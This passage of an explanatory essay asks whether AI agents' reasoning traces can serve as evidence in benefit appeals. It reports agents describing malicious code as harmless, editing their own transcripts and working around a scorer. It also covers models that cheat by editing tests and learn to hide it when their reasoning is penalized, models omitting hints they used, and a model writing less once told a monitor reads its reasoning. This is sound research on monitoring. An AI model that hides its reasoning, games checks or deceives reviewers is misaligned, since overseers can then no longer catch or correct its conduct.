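These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One agent reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Others tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, a reviewer did not make clear that an agent had deceptively described a malicious code change as harmless. The investigators found no instance of a reviewer lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

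The tenant would face none of these difficulties, because her trace is a few pages long and a lawyer could read it quickly. A journalist or inspector would face them when trying to find out how often the agent had treated letters from Alder Court as unreliable across thousands of appeals. That person would probably need AI to do much of the reading, and would have to check its work.

OpenAI also restricted what the public could see. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty quotations in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased other passages and marked where they were unsure of the meaning. The company could redact any other nonpublic information too. The investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they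 noted in the text. They acknowledged that in some drafting decisions they had considered whether companies would invite outsiders to investigate future incidents.

Readers therefore have to rely on the investigators' wording for much of the evidence about motive. A FOIA requester would be in a somewhat stronger position, because a judge can inspect the original. But these investigators saw raw traces only because OpenAI chose to share them. OpenAI also set the dates they could cover, and they agreed with the company on a list of seven questions. They could not examine, for example, how the behavior had arisen in training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

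### How much traces help on average

The Hugging Face attack was unusual, and its traces may have been unusually revealing. OpenAI published a broader set of tests in December 2025, with 13 evaluations of *monitorability* across 24 environments. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behavior, such as whether it cheated. In these tests, the monitor is another AI model that sees the agent's trace, its actions and outputs, or both.

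The evaluations use three designs:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the agent's environment, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can identify why the agent's behavior changed.
- **Process.** The agent gets a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to work out which steps the agent took.
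- **Outcome property.** The researchers can measure some feature of the result independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict that feature from the agent's reasoning or actions.

In an intervention test of the housing agent, researchers might submit the same appeal with and without the memory note about Alder Court. If the decision changed, they would check whether a monitor could find the reason in the trace.

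OpenAI scores its monitors with a measure called g-mean². In statistics, the g-mean is usually the square root of the product of two rates: the share of real cases that a test catches and the share of innocent cases that it clears. Squaring it leaves the product. A monitor that catches 80 percent of biased decisions and clears 90 percent of fair ones would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every decision would score zero because it would clear none of the fair ones.

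In almost every setting, monitors that read traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Letting the monitor reason for longer also helped more when it could read the trace. Agents that wrote longer traces were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. An agency that expected people to challenge its decisions might reasonably accept the extra computing.

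The main exception was a test of sycophancy (a model's tendency to please or agree with the user too much), where monitorability was very low. McMahon suspected ChatGPT of something close to sycophancy, so even a full trace might not have shown whether it was giving Fox the answers he seemed to want.

OpenAI also tested follow-up questions, such as asking a model whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, while the model still had its original prompt, trace and answer in context. The monitor's predictions improved, and they improved more when it could read the model's new reasoning as well as its reply. These preliminary results suggest another reason to keep traces. A reviewer could question the housing agent's model about the hospital letter months later, if the model was still available and could read its earlier reasoning. An encrypted copy of the trace might be enough for this.

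The evaluations are limited because each one tests a single property, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. They covered models from 2025, such as GPT-5 Thinking, and agencies now have newer ones. Monitorability did not fall much during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, but training that penalized the content of traces might have a different effect.

A monitor with a good average score can also be wrong about many individual cases. Suppose the agency used the monitor that scored 0.72 to check 1,000 appeals, ten of which the agent had decided partly on a building's reputation. The monitor would catch eight of the ten and wrongly flag 99 of the other 990. Staff would read 107 traces instead of 1,000, but more than nine in ten of the flagged decisions would be fair. An inspector could use the flags to decide which files to open, but the flags alone would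 not be evidence against the agency.

### Which questions need a trace

The tool-call log is the better source for many questions about the tenant's appeal if it is intact and includes results as well as requests.

| Question | Tool-call log | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|
| Which files did the agent open, and when? | Full answer | Little to add |
| What was in the memory file that day? | Full answer | Perhaps a partial quotation |
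| What did the agent write, send or change? | Full answer | Little to add |
| Which factors did it consider? | Only what it had available | Often, which ones it discussed and how it weighed them |
| What was it trying to achieve? | A guess from its actions, or from any messages it sent | Often a direct statement |
| Which alternatives did it reject? | Usually nothing | Often the only evidence |

An agency that can keep only the log or the trace should usually keep the log, because someone has to know what the agent did before asking why. But the tenant already knows that the agency denied her appeal. She needs the trace because her complaint is about how the agency treated her hospital letter.

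Neither source reveals much about officials' motives. In the grants case, the evidence of motive came from Fox's prompt, DOGE's emails and the testimony. If a supervisor at the housing agency had told the agent to distrust Alder Court, the instruction would be far better evidence of the supervisor's motive than the agent's reasoning about it.

A trace's contents are also more useful than its omissions. The tenant's lawyer could pursue the line "Give this one little weight" as a specific point. But a trace that never mentioned Alder Court would not clear the agency, because experiments on faithfulness have found that models sometimes omit factors that influenced their answers.

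## Does a trace show why the agent acted?

A trace can fail as evidence in three ways. Part of the text may be missing. Someone may have altered it after the model wrote it. Or the text may be complete and genuine but wrong about what caused the action, for instance because the model never mentioned a factor that influenced it.

Archivists distinguish between a record's *integrity*, *authenticity* and *reliability*. A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, so a trace with missing pages lacks it. A record is authentic if it is what it appears to be, with the stated author and date. A trace that someone has edited and passed off as the original lacks both integrity and authenticity. A record is reliable if readers can trust it as an accurate account of what it describes, so a trace that gives the wrong reasons for an agent's action is unreliable.

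Good custody can protect a trace's integrity and authenticity. The housing agency could save each trace where the agent cannot edit it, which is sensible because some agents in the Hugging Face attack altered their own transcripts. It could also record a hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed even one character. But neither measure makes a trace more reliable, because both also preserve any misleading statements in it.

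Even an unreliable trace is good evidence of what the agent wrote. If the trace from the tenant's appeal contains the line "Give this one little weight", the agent wrote those words while working on the appeal. It is much harder to show that they describe what decided it.

### Tests with planted hints

Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. They also correct for switches that would have happened by chance.

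The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which tested models told to think step by step. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the researchers built sets of similar cases that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but the traces didn't mention it.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this idea to reasoning models by adding hints to questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggested answer, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, and leaked grading code. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.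 The traces that left out the hint were also longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed trace may still omit what influenced the answer.

Those figures come from early reasoning models, and later results vary widely. Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. An agency that runs its own model would therefore learn little from an industry average and should test the model it uses.

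*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a study from Redwood Research, repeated the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 series, recent predecessors of today's strongest models. Anthropic had written in several system cards, the reports that accompany its models, that its newer models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to work. The study found that all thirty models still followed hints to some extent. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints at some of the highest rates and rarely mentioned doing so, but OpenAI returns only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

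The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's more recent Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats the model's skill at controlling its reasoning text and completing covert side tasks as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

All thirty models in the Redwood study were less likely to disclose a hint they had followed when the hint was correct than when it was wrong. The main measure counted a disclosure only if the trace both mentioned the hint and relied on it, and the median difference was about 34 percentage points. It fell to 19 points after the researchers dropped questions that the models could sometimes get right without help. When a mention alone was enough, the median difference was about 21 points. Young describes an earlier experiment with a similar pattern, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time.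 If this carries over to casework, it is bad for the tenant, because an agent would probably treat the note about Alder Court as useful background, and these results suggest that traces often omit such influences.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found some unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with no added hints, so the absence of planted hints in a benefit appeal doesn't guarantee a faithful trace. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than ordinary chat models, but not entirely faithful.

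### Clues that take work to use

A hint such as "I think the answer is A" is so easy to follow that a model can use it without mentioning it, then write a justification for an answer it has in effect already chosen. In August 2025, METR published a reply to the pessimistic results, based on tests with more complex hints. When a model needed written reasoning to use a hint, its trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

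When a problem is too hard to solve in one step, a model has to write down intermediate results, and anyone with the trace can read them too.

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) tested this on 11 models, following an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini models. In a typical complex hint, each letter stands for a number, starting with A = 0, and the hint gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to option C. Models often followed simple hints silently, and GPT-5.5 did so most, at 38 percentage points above its baseline. With complex hints, silent following never exceeded the baseline by more than about five points. Models that did use a complex hint generally worked it out openly.

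There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. Models may have ignored some complex hints because they couldn't decode them or were less inclined to follow them, which would keep silent following low even if the hints they did follow were no more likely to appear in the traces. Models also differ in what they need to write out. Most of the 11 needed text to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not, so a calculation that one model has to write out may not appear in its successor's trace.

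In the tenant's appeal, the agent needs a few steps to work out which of the nineteen days the hospital stay explains, so an error would probably show up in the trace. It needs almost no reasoning to distrust a letter because of the address on it, so that distrust might not show up.

### Influences that tilt the reasoning

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found influences of this kind in tasks where the model did need to write out its reasoning. In one task, the model chose among ten thyroid conditions based on a patient's details and laboratory values. The researchers removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and had the model diagnose the same patient repeatedly with and without it. They focused on cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of diagnosing the patient correctly without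 a trace.

To estimate how often a detail mattered, they used a measure that epidemiologists call the excess fraction:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the detail, and p₀ is the rate without it. If a model is right in 50 of 100 cases when it is given the patient's sex and in 40 when it is not, at least 10 of the 50 correct diagnoses, or 20 percent, depended on that detail. The true share could be higher, because the detail may also have influenced some diagnoses that the model could have reached without it.

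For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of correct diagnoses, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24 percent. The traces almost never described either one as a factor in the diagnosis. The researchers also took traces that the model had written without being given the patient's sex and inserted it at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7 percent of the usual effect, which suggests that the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis mostly by changing the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

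*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers a plausible explanation for such omissions. It argues that statements in a trace generally have a function, and mentioning an influence may not help the model finish its task. The housing agent could read the note about Alder Court and then stop looking for reasons to excuse the last fourteen days, and every sentence in its trace might still be true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) similarly cautions that a missing mention does not by itself prove a trace unfaithful. That is a fair defence of the trace as an account of the steps the model took, but it wouldn't help a tenant whose complaint is about the influence the trace left out.

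Bürger and colleagues studied harmless influences in models with at most 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the best current ones. They expect that a model would reveal a factor if using it took enough consecutive steps of reasoning, but using a building's reputation probably wouldn't take that many.

How an agent receives information also affects whether its trace shows why it acted. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also gave the models evidence of the user's own views, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When an answer matched those views, the researchers checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor it.

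On all 15 models, the traces disclosed this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Disclosure was also less common when the model had to infer the user's views from raw material such as emails than when a summary stated them. The housing agent reads its memory file through a tool, the condition with less disclosure, but its note about Alder Court is explicit. If the file contained only a list of past denials with addresses, and the agent inferred the pattern from it, the pattern would probably be less likely to appear in the trace.

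Telling the agent to cite its sources is not a reliable fix. Gema and colleagues tested a system prompt that told models to attribute every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in undisclosed influence between tools and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because undisclosed influence from the user's message increased.

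### Faithfulness and monitorability

The tenant needs a monitorable trace, one from which a reader can tell whether the agent relied on her building's reputation. It doesn't have to be faithful in the sense of fully explaining the model's computation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one property doesn't establish the other.

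One experiment used models that look for security flaws in computer code. Changing a model's internal activity along a direction associated with finding a flaw sometimes changed its verdict, which is modest evidence that the written reasoning reflected something real. But a jury of three AI models was poor at judging the analyses, even with the code, the trace and the reference answer. For one of the tested models, the jury chose the correct label 42 percent of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 53 percent of the time. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a technically impossible explanation of a memory error that the human reviewers rejected.

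In another experiment, the monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the model saw a hint from an authority, although there was no proof that the traces were faithful. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have added nothing.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that faithfulness and monitorability can also change independently. They measured faithfulness by whether a trace from one case helped an observer predict the model's answer in a similar one. After models were trained to produce shorter traces, this measure fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models answered less consistently. In most settings, monitors still detected planted influences about as well as before. The tenant mostly needs to detect what influenced the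 agent in her own case, while her neighbors want to predict how it will treat their hospital letters.

Monitors that read traces did much better than others in most of OpenAI's tests, but Gema and colleagues found less encouraging results for agents that use tools. They scored monitors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73 in all conditions. Adding the trace to the visible answer helped it slightly when the influence came from the user's message, but made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, did slightly better with the trace in both cases.

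The faithfulness scores are also open to doubt. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automated classifiers to the same traces and concluded that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model. The classifiers' overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points across 10,276 cases. When the hint was an answer suggested by a user, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

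The Redwood study had the same problem with DeepSeek-R1. It could not reproduce Anthropic's figure with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, but came close with the older Claude 3 Opus. In one disputed case, R1 worked through a contract law question, reached option B, and added, "The metadata says answer is B, so that confirms." The older judge concluded that R1 had relied on the hint, while the newer one concluded that it would have reached B anyway. Lawyers could disagree in the same way about the tenant's trace. The agent had already found that the hospital stay explained only five days, so the remark about Alder Court might have decided the appeal or only confirmed a denial the agent would have reached without it.

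Some measures test how the answer depends on the trace instead of using a judge, but they have failed too. One of the measures in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) ranked the more faithful of two models lower. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) reached its conclusion by testing such measures against a known ground truth. If a vendor tells an agency that its model is "90 percent faithful", the agency should ask which influences the vendor tested, how the model received them, and who or what judged the traces.

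### What an auditor could infer

Suppose an auditor uses a good test of the housing agent and finds that its traces give a building's reputation as a reason in 60 of every 100 appeals where reputation affected the decision. A trace that only repeats the building's address doesn't count.

The auditor still needs to know how often reputation appears in the traces of appeals it didn't affect. Suppose reputation affected 100 of 1,000 appeals, and it appears in the traces of 5 percent of the other 900.

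| | Reputation mattered | Reputation did not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions it | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Trace is silent | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A mention is strong grounds for opening a file. Reputation mattered in 60 of the 105 appeals with a mention, or 57 percent, compared with 10 percent of all appeals. But if the false-mention rate were 20 percent, there would be 180 false mentions, and reputation would have mattered in only a quarter of the appeals with a mention. The same line in the tenant's trace could therefore be fairly good or fairly weak evidence, depending on the false-mention rate, which most hint experiments don't report.

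If a trace doesn't mention a building's reputation, that proves little in a single case. Reputation still mattered in 40 of the 895 appeals whose traces didn't mention it, or about 4.5 percent. That is less than half the overall rate, so the omission is some evidence for the agency. The evidence is weaker when the memory file singles out the building. If reputation mattered in half of that building's appeals, it would have mattered in about 30 percent of those whose traces didn't mention it.

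Across many cases, the auditor can estimate the total even though nobody can identify all the affected tenants. If *m* traces out of *N* mention reputation, *s* is the share of genuine cases that traces mention, and *f* is the false-mention rate, then:

Estimated number of affected appeals = (m − fN) / (s − f)

With the figures above, this is (105 − 50) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 100 affected appeals. An auditor who forgot about false mentions would divide 105 by 0.60 and report 175.

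A factor's absence from the traces of many appeals can also be evidence that it didn't matter. If reputation had affected five appeals, and each trace had an independent 60 percent chance of mentioning it, the chance that all five would omit it is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. But the traces may not be independent, because the same agent wrote them all, often from the same memory file, and might leave out the same thing every time. In the thyroid experiment, traces almost never mentioned the patient's sex, so even a thousand traces that omitted it would have been no evidence that it didn't matter. The 60 percent rate has to come from tests in which this same agent receives information about reputation through its memory file.

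An auditor can get some of these numbers by rerunning past appeals with and without the note about Alder Court. If the agent denies 80 of 100 appeals with the note and 60 without it, the excess fraction is 20 / 80, so the note influenced at least a quarter of the denials. This works even if no trace mentions the note. It requires the original prompts, access to the same model, and the version of the memory file that the agent read, which is another reason to keep old versions of memory.

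Such reruns can't show which of the 80 tenants would have won. Bürger and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, and also warn that such comparisons rarely identify cases in which a factor had no influence. The false-mention rate is therefore harder to measure. An auditor could estimate it roughly by writing test appeals that the rules decide regardless of the building, then counting how often the traces still cite the building's reputation. Without this step, the auditor could be badly misled by an agent that listed every detail in the file as a reason, since its traces would never omit a real influence.

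### Officials' written reasons

Human officials can also give reasons that did not drive their decisions. A caseworker who distrusts Alder Court might write a letter citing nineteen days of delay and sincerely believe that was the reason. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that traces can mislead as explanations and compares the traces' failures to human bias. Nobody knows what share of officials' letters mention an improper factor that affected the decision, but it is probably well below 60 percent, because officials write these letters partly to defend the decision.

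The law holds agencies to the reasons they give, usually without testing whether those reasons are sincere. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), federal courts judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, so its lawyers generally can't defend the order later with new reasons. If a nineteen-day delay didn't justify the denial under the good-cause rule, the housing agency would normally have to reconsider the appeal, whatever the caseworker had privately thought.

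The letter binds the agency because an official signed it on its behalf. Nobody has adopted the raw trace that way, so it is better to treat it as evidence, like an internal email or notes. Courts use such documents without first deciding that they fully record anyone's thinking. A trace that mentions an improper factor 60 percent of the time could easily be the best evidence available, since the tenant's letter doesn't mention Alder Court at all.

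Officials and AI agents can each be checked in a way the other can't. A court can occasionally question an official under oath, and the official can be punished for lying. An investigator can run a model a thousand times with one sentence removed from its memory to see whether it acts differently, which nobody can do with an official. The trace helps the investigator choose which sentence to remove.

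In another tenant's case, the agency might defend itself by producing a complete, authentic trace that never mentions the building and arguing that the building's reputation played no part. The tenant could answer that the agent's traces omit reputation in 40 of every 100 cases where it matters, and ask the agency to rerun the appeal without the note.

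## Could retention rules teach models to write misleading traces?

The auditor's estimates depend on the finding that the housing agent's traces mention a building's reputation in 60 of every 100 appeals where reputation matters. That rate applies to one model, and the model's developer could change it by training. If a retention law led developers to lower the rate to 10 in 100, agencies would keep far more text and learn less from it.

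For that to happen, five things would have to follow one another:

1. Agencies keep reasoning traces.
2. Outsiders read them.
3. Embarrassing passages bring complaints or lawsuits.
4. Developers train their next models to write cleaner traces.
5. The models learn to leave the embarrassing part out of the trace while still acting on it.

Keeping a trace on a server does not change the model that wrote it, so step 1 is harmless by itself. Step 2 requires someone to request the trace and an official or judge to release it. Step 3 requires a reader to object and the objection to reach the developer. The tenant would complain to the housing agency, which might never tell its vendor.

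Step 4 happens only if the developer puts training pressure on traces by rewarding or penalizing a model for what they contain. A developer can choose not to do this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) repeats the company's commitment not to apply such pressure directly to its most advanced reasoning models. Step 5, by contrast, is a side effect of training that the developer may neither intend nor notice.

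An agency could also bypass the developer and tell its agent never to comment on a tenant's building. That would change the traces without any training, if the model could comply.

### What a penalty on the trace rewards

A small calculation shows why step 5 might follow from step 4. Suppose a developer trains a model on old housing appeals and gives it a reward of 1 each time it matches the original caseworker's decision. The caseworkers were hard on appeals from certain buildings, so a model that decides by address always matches them. This shortcut is cheating, because the rules tell the model to weigh the evidence. An honest review matches the caseworker with probability *q*. To discourage cheating, the developer has a second model read each trace and subtract a penalty *p* from the reward if the trace mentions the shortcut.

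| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Goes by the address and writes that it did | 1 − p |
| Goes by the address and writes only about dates and documents | 1 |
| Reviews the evidence honestly | q |

Let *q* be 0.7 and *p* be 0.5. Cheating openly earns 0.5, less than the 0.7 for honest work, so the penalty makes it unattractive. But cheating with a clean trace still earns 1, which beats honest work whenever *q* is below 1. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because *p* appears only in the first row.

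The developer can change the second row only by checking the decision as well as the text, for instance by rerunning the appeal with a different address. If this check catches cheating with probability *c* and cancels the reward, cheating with a clean trace earns 1 − *c* on average. Honest work then earns more if *c* is greater than 1 − *q*, which is 0.3 in this example. On harder appeals, where an honest review succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the check would have to catch more than 80 percent of the cheating. Adding a penalty *f* to the lost reward lowers this threshold to (1 − *q*) / (1 + *f*), so a penalty of 1 would halve it.

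In real training, reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model already produces some of the time, so the model can't choose freely among these options. Some cheating is too complicated to carry out without written reasoning. If cheating with a clean trace succeeds only with probability *r*, it beats honest work only when *r* is greater than *q*. That would protect traces on difficult tasks, but not on easy ones such as distrusting a letter because of its address, where *r* would be close to 1.

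### OpenAI's test of penalizing bad reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports what happened when OpenAI deliberately applied such a penalty.

OpenAI researchers first measured how much reading a model's traces helps a monitor catch cheating. An advanced model being trained on programming tasks had found two ways to get credit without doing the work. It could quit before all the tests had run, or make the software skip them. GPT-4o, a weaker model, monitored it and caught 95 percent of this cheating when it could read the traces as well as the actions, and 60 percent when it saw only the actions and final outputs.

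For the main experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model. In each task, the model received a small codebase with some failing tests and earned a reward if every test passed. The instructions prohibited editing the tests, but nothing stopped the model from doing so. Afterwards, the researchers undid any changes to the tests and ran them again. If the code now failed, they counted the attempt as cheating. This let them measure cheating without relying on the trace.

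One version of the model earned its reward only for passing the tests. It cheated more and more as training went on, but it wrote openly about the cheating. By about halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the traces was catching nearly all of it.

A second version earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. It cheated less than the first version and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating the monitor caught fell to near zero. In a typical trace, the model considered sensible ways to fix the code, then changed a test to make it pass.

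The calculation above doesn't predict the increase in honest work. A likely explanation is that the model had to happen upon cheating that got past the monitor before training could reinforce it. The timing fits, since the penalty was a plain improvement early in training and such cheating began to rise quickly only about a quarter of the way through. Baker and colleagues could see the change because they had a separate test for cheating. A developer responding to public complaints might have no such test. It would see the embarrassing lines disappear and could reasonably conclude that the training had worked.

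The experiment was harsher than anything a records law would cause directly. The penalty applied throughout training, whereas complaints would concern a handful of published traces. The monitor also had no access to the model's actions, so it could not detect an edited test. The cheating was simple, and the researchers expected more complicated schemes to be harder to carry out without writing about them, at least for the models of the time. Still, the basic effect seems robust, since *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* has reproduced it on open models in two settings.

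Baker and colleagues concluded that developers should probably avoid training models to change what their traces say, even if the models end up somewhat less capable or more expensive to run. They also listed reasons a developer might do it anyway, one of which is similar to the situation under a disclosure law. Text that users see has to comply with the company's usage policies, so a company that shows traces to users has a motive to train the model to write compliant ones. They suggested showing users a summary written by another model and leaving the raw trace as it is. A law that entitled the tenant to the raw trace would rule out that solution for the traces it covered.

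### Two companies that graded traces by accident

The experiment involved deliberate, heavy pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed cases of lighter pressure that neither company intended.

In an April 2026 report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's traces in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). These episodes were all in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Office tasks are probably the closest of the three to the housing agent's work. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

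Exposing a trace to the reward process does not necessarily penalize what it contains. A program that only compares the final number with the right one gives the same score whatever the trace says. But in some cases the reward came from preference models, which judge how good a response seems and could have reacted to the reasoning. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how the model reasons. In one test, the model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. The success rate on attempts with long traces rose from about zero to 3.8 percent between models, but too much else had changed to attribute the increase to the error.

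Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that this was at least the second independent error of its kind at the company. An earlier one exposed traces in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8 percent of the examples were affected, the chance of drawing 100 clean ones is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have missed the smaller error at least 99 times in 100.

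These mistakes show that step 4 of the chain can happen without anyone deciding to do it. A company that sincerely promises never to train on traces can still do so by accident.

OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in May 2026. Using a tool it had built to scan its training runs for this problem, it found that some of the models grading responses had been able to read the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of attempts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm. Access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its score unaffected.

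Redwood had seen an early draft of OpenAI's account. Its reviewer mostly agreed with the account and wrote that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is narrow. If a model very occasionally mentioned a troubling goal in its traces, and the grader marked it down only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal and change in no other way. Its general monitorability score would then stay the same. Redwood put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3 percent.

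A weak influence can also add up over a very long training run. Redwood supposed the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If traces influenced the affected grader only 1 percent of the time, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have come under some pressure, more than in almost any published experiment on the subject.

Redwood's narrow concern applies more strongly to a records law. Complaints about published traces would mostly concern a few kinds of statement, such as remarks about a neighborhood or an applicant's nationality. A model that learned to avoid only those remarks would do as well as before on a general test of monitorability, but its trace would no longer contain the one line that was useful to the tenant's lawyer.

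### Pressure that spreads from the answers

Both reviews suggest that accidental grading may matter less than ordinary training. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into traces than OpenAI's do. It thinks the main reason is that Anthropic's models separate thinking from answering only weakly, so training on the answers also shapes the traces.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found this kind of spread in experiments where the grader never saw the traces. It identifies two causes. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalize to writing safe-looking traces. And because each token depends on the text before it, a safe-looking trace makes a safe answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces that kind of trace.

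In the housing agency's case, a complaint about the *letter* could eventually make the trace blander, even if the developer had a strict rule against grading traces. But developers already train heavily on their models' answers for reasons unrelated to archives, so a records law would add very little to the existing pressure on traces.

### When a model knows that someone reads its trace

A model might also write differently because it has learned from its instructions or training data that other people will see its reasoning. Agents in the Hugging Face attack were already working around a scorer that they expected to read their transcripts.

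A model can act on this knowledge only if it can control what it writes in its traces. Early in 2026, most models could barely do so. OpenAI's controllability study gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The most advanced models followed these instructions in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of their traces. Often the trace included a statement that the model was breaking the instruction, yet the model kept breaking it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both reduced it. In one small open model, control fell more than tenfold during training.

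OpenAI called the result good news but did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. Control has since risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, compares models on traces of similar length because long traces are harder to control. GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Its control also increased during reinforcement learning, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

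The instruction to avoid certain words is very close to what a nervous agency might ask for. Telling the housing agent to leave buildings out of its reasoning would probably have failed in early 2026, but it might well work with a model like Astra. The note in the memory file could keep influencing appeals.

OpenAI also tested what happens when Astra merely knows about a monitor. The researchers instructed it to attack a planted target in an isolated environment, so that the monitor would have something to find. When they did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the traces caught every successful attack. When they added a sentence telling Astra that a monitor could read only its reasoning, it wrote much less, though nobody had asked it to hide anything, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks came with no trace. A monitor that could also see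 the actions still caught every one.

This is the most direct evidence that a model can change its trace when it knows someone will read it, but it comes from an artificial setup in which the model was instructed to do something plainly incriminating. The effect also did not appear in every test. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a knowledge test, mentioning the monitor made no clear difference unless the researchers also told the model to avoid detection. Still, the evidence gives agencies some reason not to tell their AI agents that their reasoning is a public record.

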